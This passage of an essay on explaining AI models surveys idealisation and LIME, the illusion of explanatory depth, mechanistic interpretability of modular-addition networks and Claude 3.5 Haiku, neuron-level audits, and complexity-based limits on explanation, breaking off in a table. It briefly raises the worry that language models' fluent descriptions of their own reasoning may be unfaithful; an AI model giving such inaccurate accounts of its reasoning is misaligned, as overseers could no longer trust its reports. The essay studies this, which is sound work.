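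Not everyone can see a theory's consequences, and de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, accept that a theory's intelligibility depends on context and can change over time. A small network used a Fourier method for modular addition, and that method is presumably intelligible to an engineer who works with Fourier transforms every day, but to few other people.

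If truth isn't the standard, something else has to separate useful falsehoods from plain mistakes. Catherine Elgin argues that a falsehood must be "true enough", meaning that its distance from the truth is negligible for the part it plays. A theory of gases can assume that molecules never interact as a simplification, but not as its central claim about what gases are. Potochnik argues in *Idealization and Many Aims* that the purpose matters too. Population biologists often assume an infinite population, which removes genetic drift, the chance variation in how common a trait is. The assumption helps researchers see what natural selection contributed, even where drift also had some effect, but it would ruin a study of drift.

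Potochnik requires three things for understanding. The person must grasp a causal pattern, including the conditions under which it holds, the phenomenon must really fit the pattern, and the pattern must bear on what the person wants to know. She imagines a can of hairspray in a hot car. It fits the gas law, and the car around it fits the pattern of the greenhouse effect, so the better explanation depends on whether someone is asking about the can or the heat. (Real hairspray cans usually contain liquid propellant too, which evaporates as it warms and pushes the pressure up much faster than the gas law predicts. Anyone who applied the law there would not have grasped its conditions.)

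Philosophers still disagree about whether the false assumption itself helps anyone understand. In *Non-Factive Understanding*, Doyle, Egan and colleagues agree with Elgin that radical departures from the truth need not prevent understanding. Philosophers such as John Greco and Jonathan Kvanvig disagree. Michael Strevens suggests that when physicists set the forces between molecules to zero, they are telling each other that these forces make no difference to the result. If so, what a student learns from the false assumption is true. On either view, the pattern has to hold at least roughly for real gases.

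### Explanations of AI as simplified models

Andrés Páez applied these ideas to AI in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can't judge an explanation until they have said what understanding the model would mean for the explanation's audience. He also thought that few explanations of machine learning could be strictly true, and that they don't have to be for people to understand it.

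*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) gives the most detailed defence of this approach. Its main example is LIME, which explains outputs without looking inside the model. To explain why a bank's network rejected an application, LIME makes many copies of it with a different salary or total debt and runs each one through the network. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights show which items matter most for applications like this one.

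Critics call LIME's weighted sum a rationalisation that produces only "ersatz understanding", because it works nothing like the network and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher grants both facts but denies that the conclusion follows, because the gas law also misdescribes how its target works and gets some cases wrong. He finds three benefits of scientific idealisation in LIME. It is simple enough to follow. It marks some influences as unimportant by setting them to zero. And it ignores large changes, which are real causes in the network but of little use to someone who wants to know what to do next time. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier good at telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background.

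The comparison with physics is weaker in one respect. Physicists know when the gas law breaks down and have a better equation for those cases. A loan applicant who receives a LIME chart has no way to tell when it is unreliable, and often the bank doesn't either. Fleisher concedes that different methods often rank different features as the most important for the same decision, and that successful uses may be rare so far. His argument shows that a simplified, partly false account of a network can give understanding, but each account has to be tested to see whether it does.

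Räz sees the same tension in every explanation, between being understandable and being true to the facts, and he doesn't expect a single notion of interpretability to resolve it. He classifies explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it. One explanation might use the trained model to explain a single prediction, while another might use the way the model was trained to explain its success on new data. These explanations require different evidence, and succeeding at one doesn't mean succeeding at the other. When only a simplified explanation is available, he would prefer that people also hear how complicated the best available explanation is and how much is still unknown.

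### The feeling of having understood

If an explanation succeeds when someone understands, and people judge their understanding by how it feels, then a false but satisfying story succeeds. That would be a serious defect, because the feeling is unreliable. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, write out step by step how the devices worked, and then rate themselves again. The ratings fell because people had mistaken vague familiarity for knowledge of the mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found it much weaker for facts, procedures and the plots of films, so general overconfidence can't account for it.

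The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in the same year that the sense of understanding comes partly from overconfidence and hindsight bias. As *Understanding Physics* (2021) summarises his argument, even scientists have throughout history felt that they understood things when their explanations were wrong, so the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

AI makes the problem worse, because developers can tune explanations to please their recipients. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) defines a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, and warns that explanations can create an illusion of accountability. In one of its examples, a bank explains a credit decision by "employment stability" when its model doesn't use that information. The applicant might find this convincing, and its fit with what the applicant already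 believes would count in its favour. The definition therefore needs a separate requirement of faithfulness to the model, which the paper also discusses. Language models' fluent descriptions of their own reasoning raise the same worry.

Van Fraassen would agree that satisfaction is no sign of truth. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, another chapter of his 1980 book, he treats explanatory power as a reason to use a theory rather than a reason to believe it. But this doesn't give us a way to tell real understanding from a false sense of it.

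The usual reply is to judge understanding by what a person can do, rather than by whether they feel they understand. Fleisher says that a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation of it and can use the information about causal patterns that it contains. We can test this by asking for predictions. Someone who understands the wolf classifier should predict that it will call a husky in snow a wolf, and that painting out the snow will change the answer. If the predictions fail, the person has a story about the classifier but doesn't understand it. The predictions have to be about new cases, since anyone can make up a story that fits the known ones, and de Regt's reviewer worries that his conditions allow such just-so stories. The test should also include interventions, since prediction alone may not be enough, as the barometer example shows.

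With that addition the view comes close to Woodward's, and both Potochnik and Fleisher borrow his notion of causation. It still differs in making explanation depend on the person receiving it. Fleisher can reject a network's full equations as an explanation because nobody can use them, which is harder to justify on the causal account. He can also say that one statement explains a decision to an engineer but not to the applicant, and that a partly false summary sometimes explains it better than the exact truth. A defender of the causal account could accept all this and call it a theory of communicating explanations. Which label is right seems to matter little for the study of AI. But if explanation requires understanding, which comes in degrees, it makes little sense to call an output "fully explained" without saying to whom and for what purpose.

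### Understanding the model without understanding the world

A person may pass all of these tests and still learn nothing about the subject the model deals with. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". Many scientists who train networks on brain scans or earthquake data care mainly about the second kind of question.

Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a machine learning model is link uncertainty, not opacity. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of evidence connecting the patterns a model relies on with causes in the world. A network that classifies skin lesions can improve our understanding of disease even if nobody can follow its computation, because dermatologists already have good evidence that a lesion's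 appearance is connected with disease. For a network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs, there is no comparable evidence connecting appearance with orientation, and looking inside the network wouldn't provide any.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, turn this into a general argument. Scientists who explain a model to learn about the world check that the model is reliable, by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and that the explanation is faithful, by comparing it with the model. Neither check tests whether the model reaches its answers in the way the world produces the outcomes.

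In their first case, which is real, researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and the networks did well on images held back from training. Faithful explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which happened to mark them differently. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

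More testing exposed that shortcut, but it can't expose all of them. Suppose sick patients everywhere lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones. A network that relies on position would then make the same predictions as one that relies on signs of disease, on every available image. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would need images of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position, or images from a ward that positions everyone the same way. They would only think to look for these if they already had an idea of how position and disease could be separated.

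The last case involves no shortcut. Two models match the phenomenon on every possible input, but one uses the same internal steps as the phenomenon and the other uses different steps. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who has only one of the models can't tell which one it is from its reliability and the faithfulness of its explanation. If she concludes that the phenomenon works as her model does, she can be right only by luck.

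Oh and Jin apply this to circuits as well as to methods like LIME, since a more detailed description of a network is still a description of the network. They consider whether scientists could avoid this problem by building known causes into a model's design, and answer that this knowledge would then come from the scientists, not from the explanation. An explained model can offer only a hypothesis about how the phenomenon might work, and the hypothesis deserves attention only if it fits existing theory or scientists can test it. To support a claim about lungs, for example, researchers need evidence from lungs. The argument doesn't count against explanations of why a network gave a particular output, because those are about the network itself.

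## The case that outputs can be fully explained

Researchers who expect to explain networks' outputs often start from the fact that much of a network can be inspected. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe the main obstacle as complexity rather than opacity, and argue that there are regularities beneath it. They want a theory of how training works, similar to mechanics in physics, that leaves out some detail, because a theory as detailed as the thing it describes would be of little use.

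A more ambitious claim is that people can explain what an individual trained model does. Goodfire, a company whose business is interpretability, gives one version of this claim in *on optimism for interpretability*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most careful philosophical version.

### What training leaves inside a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the Explanatory View Hypothesis, the claim that neural networks contain implicit explanations of their own outputs, which researchers can extract and understand. Their argument starts from generalisation, a network's ability to do well on inputs it wasn't trained on. Data sampled from the world reflects the world's regularities. For example, a table of a pendulum's positions over an hour might have thousands of rows, but an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce it. A network that predicts well on new data has presumably learned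 regularities of this kind, so it should be possible to describe what it learned more briefly than by listing its answers. A network trained on randomised data can only memorise, so it has no such structure to find.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the idealised account of this learned structure the "ur-explanation". If an ur-explanation exists, an explanation of a network can be wrong even when it predicts every output. Suppose one calculator multiplies by repeated addition and another looks up the answers in a table. A description of the first predicts everything the second displays. They would call this description behaviourally faithful to the second calculator but not explanatorily faithful, because explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match. In a network, these steps are the activations at each layer.

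They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

- Model-level: the explanation concerns the network and its output probabilities, leaving aside the software around it.
- Ontic: it refers to things that are really there in the network. An account that relied on convenient fictions, as the ideal gas law relies on molecules that take up no room, would fail.
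- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the process from cause to effect without unexplained gaps.
- Falsifiable: an experiment could show that it is wrong.

These conditions are strict. Fleisher's defence of LIME as a useful idealisation, for example, doesn't satisfy the second, and very little published work on large models satisfies the third.

The argument from generalisation is also incomplete, because it supports the existence of structure but doesn't show that people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that compressing a file into a zip archive doesn't generally make it easier to understand. They therefore need a further premise, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided it belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand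 most of what is important. Both forms assume people have plenty of time, good teaching and tools such as external memory.

The idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who compares minds to computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Similarly, perhaps any sufficiently general mind can follow any explanation that another such mind uses. Nobody has yet defined the class of intelligences this would apply to, or said how to measure "most", so the principle is more of a research programme than a thesis someone could prove today.

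The claim that outputs can be fully explained would be false if models relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect a model's outputs but which nobody could translate into human terms. A little evidence on this comes from chess. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Been Kim of Google DeepMind had grandmasters learn concepts from the chess program AlphaZero by solving board puzzles, without verbal explanations. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas, though it is hard to say how completely. So a concept that nobody has put into words may still be teachable. But chess is a favourable case, because the grandmasters had already spent their lives on it. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions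 in physics that physicists can't understand, although he thinks AI tools might break them into manageable pieces.

### How a network adds numbers modulo 113

The most complete explanation of a trained network concerns a very small one. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) studies a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. Training used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Since memorised answers don't help with unseen sums, the network must have learned a general method.

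The method treats addition as rotation around a circle. It has four steps:

1. The network converts each input into a point on a circle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network represents the angle by its cosine and sine.

2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points into the point for the sum. With $\theta = w_k a$ and $\phi = w_k b$ as the two angles, they rely on the identities

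$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi,$$

$$\sin(\theta+\phi) = \sin\theta\cos\phi + \cos\theta\sin\phi.$$

3. For every possible answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which has its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

4. The network does this at five frequencies, $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$, and adds the results, so the score for $c$ is approximately

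$$z_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are constants.

At frequency 14, the number 100 sits 44/113 of the way round the circle and 50 sits 22/113 of the way round, so 100 + 50 is at 66/113, where 37 also sits. Taking the remainder needs no separate step, because a full turn leads back to the same place. One frequency is not enough to single out 37, because 29 and 45 sit right next to it on this circle and would score 0.998 against its 1. They are also fairly close to 37 at frequencies 41 and 42, but at 35 and 52 they are far away and score about −0.99 and −0.42. If all five frequencies had equal weight, 37 would score 5, while 29 and 45 would score about 1.4.

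Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm by studying the weights and activations, and several of their measurements support it. Only six frequencies have a substantial magnitude in the representations of the input numbers, and the rest of the network uses five of them. The formula in step 4 accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the scores across all inputs and candidate answers. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency.

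They also intervened on the network, replacing those 433 neurons' activations with the values from the fitted expressions. Accuracy didn't change, and the loss, a measure of how far off the predictions are, rose by only 3 percent. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the scores seriously harmed performance, while deleting everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent.

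This last result strongly suggests that the network's correct answers come from the five frequencies. It also shows that the formula, though the most thorough explanation available, is only approximate, because the network also computes something that makes its predictions slightly worse. The loss was already tiny, so the difference has no practical effect on the answers.

The explanation also revealed progress during training that the accuracy figures had hidden. Nanda and colleagues tracked the method's development by measuring how well the network did with only the key frequencies, and how badly it did without them. The method formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network was still failing on unseen pairs. The sudden improvement came later, as the network lost the memorised answers. An account of the finished network thus also helped to explain how it developed,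 which is good evidence that the account does more than fit the data.

The work took much manual effort, and Nanda and colleagues say larger models would need automated methods. Their network also had a single task with a known mathematical structure. A researcher who understood that structure could recognise the trigonometry in the weights, but nobody has a comparable theory of the tasks a general language model performs.

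### The clock and the pizza

Similar networks can learn to add by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the rotation method, which they call the Clock. A network with constant attention, which mixed information from the two inputs in fixed proportions whatever the inputs were, used a method they call the Pizza.

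The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. In clock arithmetic, for example, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint. The method is named after the slices these lines cut the circle into.

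The two methods predict different scores for a candidate answer:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

$$\text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. A network using the Pizza method should therefore be less confident about such pairs, and the constant-attention network was. When Zhong and colleagues restricted this network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. Using several circles together compensates for this weakness, since numbers opposite each other on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

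The 75 percent figure is a reason for caution about judging explanations by how well they fit. A researcher who knew only the Clock could have fitted it to this network, explained three quarters of the variance, and attributed the rest to noise, but would have been wrong about how the network adds. A pattern that the two methods predicted differently revealed the difference, and looking for it required a second hypothesis.

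The result still gives optimists some support, because the Pizza is understandable too. Zhong and colleagues could also explain why the second network learned it instead of the Clock. The Clock requires multiplying the inputs together, which attention can do when it varies with the input, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. Some other networks learned more complicated methods, or several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel.

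Researchers have since looked for what these solutions have in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) seeks a single abstract description of the different circuits. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. If such regularities are common, researchers won't have to analyze each new network from scratch.

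### Tracing one answer through a language model

Nobody can analyse a commercial language model weight by weight as Nanda and colleagues did with their small network. In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team introduced circuit tracing, which explains one output at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The method begins with a replacement model. The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks using features in place of neurons. They train it to use few features at a time, so that people are more likely to recognise what each one represents. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. It imitates the original imperfectly, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms that make up the difference. They also fix the attention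 pattern, which determines how much information moves from each position to each other position, at the values recorded in the original run. With both adjustments, the replacement produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

From this they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the correction terms and the likely outputs. An arrow from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ has the strength

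$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight on the direct paths between them. Fixing the attention pattern makes these contributions simply add up. The full graph is too big to read, so software removes the nodes with little influence on the output, and people group the remaining features by meaning.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to raise the score of "Austin". A weaker route led directly from Dallas to Austin. To test this account, the researchers replaced the Texas activations in the original model with California activations taken from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento".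 A memorised association between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so the experiment is good evidence that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Two of the gaps come from the method itself. It takes the attention pattern as given, so it cannot explain why information about Dallas moved to the end of the sentence. Its correction terms also stand for computation that nobody has interpreted. An attribution graph is therefore a partial local explanation. It would fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement of a causal chain without gaps, though researchers can use it to answer what-if questions that nobody could have answered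 from the raw record.

### Superposition and the case for reading neurons directly

Circuit tracing uses a second network because researchers had concluded that the original network's neurons were unreadable. They called a neuron polysemantic if it responded to apparently unrelated things, and the leading explanation for such neurons was superposition.

Two neurons can illustrate how superposition would work. Their activations define a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network could represent three features by using three directions 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, the network measures how far the activations extend in that feature's direction. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, it reads 1 and the other two read −½. Many networks turn negative values into zero, which removes the error. But if two features are present, both at strength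 1, each reads ½ instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only when features rarely occur together. Thousands of neurons have room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, and a single neuron would then contribute to many unrelated features.

Cammarata, who helped produce the early evidence for this picture, now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. He argues that the neuron that responded to cat faces and car fronts was detecting a V shape common to both. The first published circuit said to show superposition had a car feature spread over a set of neurons for dogs. He points out that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out, as it would have to if the network were storing the car feature there. He doesn't know of any other published circuit that spreads a feature over neurons for something else and later reads it back out.

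He also retrained the old image model with design improvements that had since become standard. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated features when they run short of neurons, the smallest versions should have done so the most. Instead, their neurons represented broader categories. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had several specialised neurons. This is his strongest argument because the two hypotheses predict different results, but it concerns image models.

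For language models, he relies on preliminary audits. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons in an older model interpretable, even on its most generous measure. The model, the tools and the measure all changed between the two studies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from networks being cleaner than people thought.

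Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires new uses during training that branch off from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the combination was arbitrary.

His colleagues at Goodfire ran more controlled tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its layers contain many small MLP blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations on each pass, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They then traced what drives each neuron and what its output affects, and found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest.

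Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given these descriptions, another model could tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That is a fairly easy test. For example, one neuron mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare second role for tornadoes, and a description that left out the tornadoes would probably still do well. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and put back activations predicted from its description alone. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The agents' descriptions also made it possible to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A mere summary of familiar examples would be unlikely to allow that, so these results partly meet the demand for predictions about new cases.

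### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

The headline percentages depend on what researchers choose to count, as Cammarata himself says. The neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that counts as one function or several is a matter of judgement. If he counts only strong activations, the share of neurons without arbitrary mixtures rises to about 97 percent in the small samples he has examined closely. Similar choices affect the 2.9 percent result. inneratom-ai notes that Tigges and colleagues left one block untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their procedure, or 12 percent if all the neurons are ranked together, compared with the reported 7.8 percent.

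There is no agreed measure for settling such disputes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, proposes comparing explanations by their accuracy and simplicity, but says it is an open question how to measure simplicity.

The test material also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, asks how the descriptions would fare on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. People wanted interpretability largely to anticipate surprising behaviour, and surprises are least likely on ordinary text.

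A description of when a neuron fires can also miss what it does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output, whether the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the authorship of the fourth Gospel. An automated description, of the kind the research lab Transluce published in 2024, listed the inputs that activate the neuron but didn't mention John. The neuron's effect on the output explains why it fires on two such different topics. Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually recalls a fact by several routes at once, so making it get the fact wrong generally means changing many neurons. These neurons are mostly related to the fact, which makes each route easier to understand, but explaining the answer still means following all of them.

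The optimistic case has the least evidence that a person could follow all the neurons involved. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 percent. A reader with a perfect description of each neuron would still have to work out how they combine. There has been some progress on this, and inneratom-ai credits Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

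According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, found the essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Hilton's figure needn't contradict Cammarata's 90 percent, because knowing what a part responds to is much less than understanding the computation it belongs to.

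The explanation of the modular addition network is short because 433 neurons implement one formula with five frequencies. Once researchers knew the formula, they no longer needed to describe the neurons one by one. For a language model, researchers have good descriptions of many neurons and partial graphs for some answers, but they haven't yet found statements that replace hundreds of thousands of neuron descriptions in the same way. Explanatory Optimism requires that such statements exist and that people can understand them.

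## The case that no full explanation is possible

Some theorists think no explanation of a large language model can be both short and complete, and two recent papers try to prove it. Both papers measure complexity by the length of the shortest possible description, an idea that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov and others introduced in the 1960s.

### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a string $y$ and a fixed programming language $U$, it is

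$$K(y) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = y\},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. For example, a string that repeats "01" a million times has two million characters, but the program `print("01"*1000000)` produces it and has only 19. A record of two million coin flips almost certainly has no such program, and the best anyone can do is write it out in full. This follows from counting. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs that are more than ten bits shorter. Programs can therefore shorten fewer than one string in a thousand by more than ten bits.

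The choice of programming language makes little difference to an object's Kolmogorov complexity, because a program can include an interpreter for another language, which adds only a fixed length. A bigger drawback is that no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every object. Finding a short program shows that an object's complexity is low, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is high.

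Functions have a complexity too. $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that gives $f(x)$ for every input $x$. It can be far smaller than the network that computes $f$. If a trained network adds every pair of numbers modulo 113 correctly, then `(a+b)%113` gives the same answers, however many weights the network has. (Reproducing the network's exact scores as well would take a much longer program.)

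### A perfect explanation is as complex as the model

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an explanation of a model $f$ as a function $g$ that approximates $f$ and that people can interpret. Its worst-case error is the largest distance between $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ on any input, and its expected error is the average distance over the inputs the model receives. The paper's central result is that an explanation with no error must have a complexity of at least $K(f)$, the complexity of the model itself.

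If $g$ has no worst-case error, then $g(x) = f(x)$ for every $x$, so any program that computes $g$ also computes $f$. The shortest program for $f$ therefore can't be longer than the shortest one for $g$, so $K(f) \le K(g)$. Since $f$ is itself an error-free explanation of $f$, the minimum is exactly $K(f)$.

This nearly restates the definition. It leaves open whether $K(f)$ is large for real models and how wrong a simpler explanation would have to be. Suppose a program reports whether a 1,000-bit number is even, but gives the wrong answer for one number chosen at random. An exact description has to include that number, so it needs about 1,000 bits. The description "it reports whether the number is even" is far shorter and is wrong for one input out of $2^{1000}$.

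Rao's lower bound on the error is the smallest distance between a correct output and any other output. For yes-or-no answers, this makes the worst-case error the maximum possible, but a wrong answer on a single input is enough for that. For continuous outputs, other values can be arbitrarily close to the correct one, so the bound is zero.

Rao also claims that every simpler explanation has some expected error, but this can be false if some inputs have zero probability. If all the probability is on a single input $x_0$, the constant function $g(x) = f(x_0)$ has no expected error, however complicated $f$ is elsewhere. Rao tries to cover such cases by taking a simple function that matches $f$ on the inputs that occur and adding corrections for the rest. Rao assumes that the result would be a shorter description of $f$ than the shortest one, which would be a contradiction. But the corrections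 can take any number of bits, so the result need not be shorter. When only expected error counts, a perfect explanation needs to be only as complex as the simplest function that agrees with $f$ on the inputs that occur. For a language model, that function could be much simpler than $f$, since nearly all possible strings of text are gibberish that nobody will ever type.

Short explanations of random functions can't avoid large errors. If a function takes $n$ bits and a coin flip decides each yes-or-no answer, a full table of its answers has $2^n$ bits. Rao's counting argument shows that an explanation shorter than about 18 percent of the table almost certainly gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. For 20-bit inputs, the table has about a million bits and the limit is about 189,000. Rao claims the same error rate for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is too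 strong. A program could store three quarters of the table and give the more common answer for the rest, and it would be wrong on at most an eighth of the inputs. Trained networks also aren't random functions. If they generalise, they have learned regularities, so the result applies at most to whatever they have memorised.

For models whose outputs change smoothly with their inputs, an explanation can divide the space of inputs into small boxes and state one value for each. Ten divisions per input give 1,000 boxes for three inputs and $10^{20}$ for twenty. Rao concludes that models with many inputs are especially hard to explain, but these counts are upper limits on the number of boxes needed. A function that always gives the same output is smooth, and one number explains it regardless of how many inputs it has. Rao also shows that the number of boxes depends on the effective number of dimensions.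 If each data point has 1,000 measurements but the data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the number of boxes grows with the exponent 10 instead of 1,000.

Rao argues from these results that regulators face a trilemma, in which they can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow and negligible error all at once. The results show that the error can't be zero, but they leave open whether it can be negligible.

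### Four conditions that conflict

Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that four conditions can't all hold: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can understand the explanation.

Any three of these are possible together. In slides for a talk on the result, Suzuki and Wang describe a chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI". One line explains the chatbot perfectly, but the chatbot is useless. A program that repeats the user's prompt is just as easy to explain and performs its task perfectly, but the task is trivial. The code and weights of a good language model are a completely faithful explanation of it, but nobody can read them.

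Let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives the complete output $y$ in response to the prompt $x$. Performance is measured by the log-perplexity $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ of the right output, which is low when the model gives that output a high probability. An explanation $e_x$ is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired accuracy. Suzuki and Wang rely only on the fact that an explanation has to be fairly short for people to understand it. The complexity of the task is $C(y \mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces the right output when given the prompt.

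With $\ell(e_X)$ for the length of the explanation in bits, and averages taken over prompts and right outputs, their theorem is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(e_X)\right] \;\gtrsim\; \mathbb{E}\left[C(Y \mid X)\right].$$

The symbol $\gtrsim$ means that the inequality leaves out a constant and a term that grows only with the logarithm of the explanation's length.

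The proof uses data compression. Someone who has the explanation for a prompt can calculate the probability of every output and lay the outputs side by side along a line from 0 to 1, so that each takes up a stretch as long as its probability. They can then identify any output by a binary fraction that falls in its stretch. Short stretches need more digits, and a stretch of length $q$ needs about $-\log_2 q$ of them. If three outputs have probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, for example, the codes 0, 10 and 11 are enough. The explanation, these digits and a fixed decoding program together form a program that produces $y$ from $x$. It can't be shorter than the shortest such program, so

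$$C(y \mid x) \;\le\; \ell(e_x) - \log_2 Q(y \mid x) + \text{overhead}.$$

The overhead covers the decoder and a few bits to mark where the explanation ends. Averaging both sides gives the theorem.

Suppose a model has to recite a directory of 1,000 ten-digit phone numbers that a company assigned at random. Each number contains $\log_2 10^{10} \approx 33.2$ bits, so the complexity of the right output is about 33,200 bits. Ignoring the overhead, the theorem gives these minimum lengths:

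| Model | Log-perplexity | Minimum length of a faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recites every number with near certainty | about 0 | 33,200 bits |
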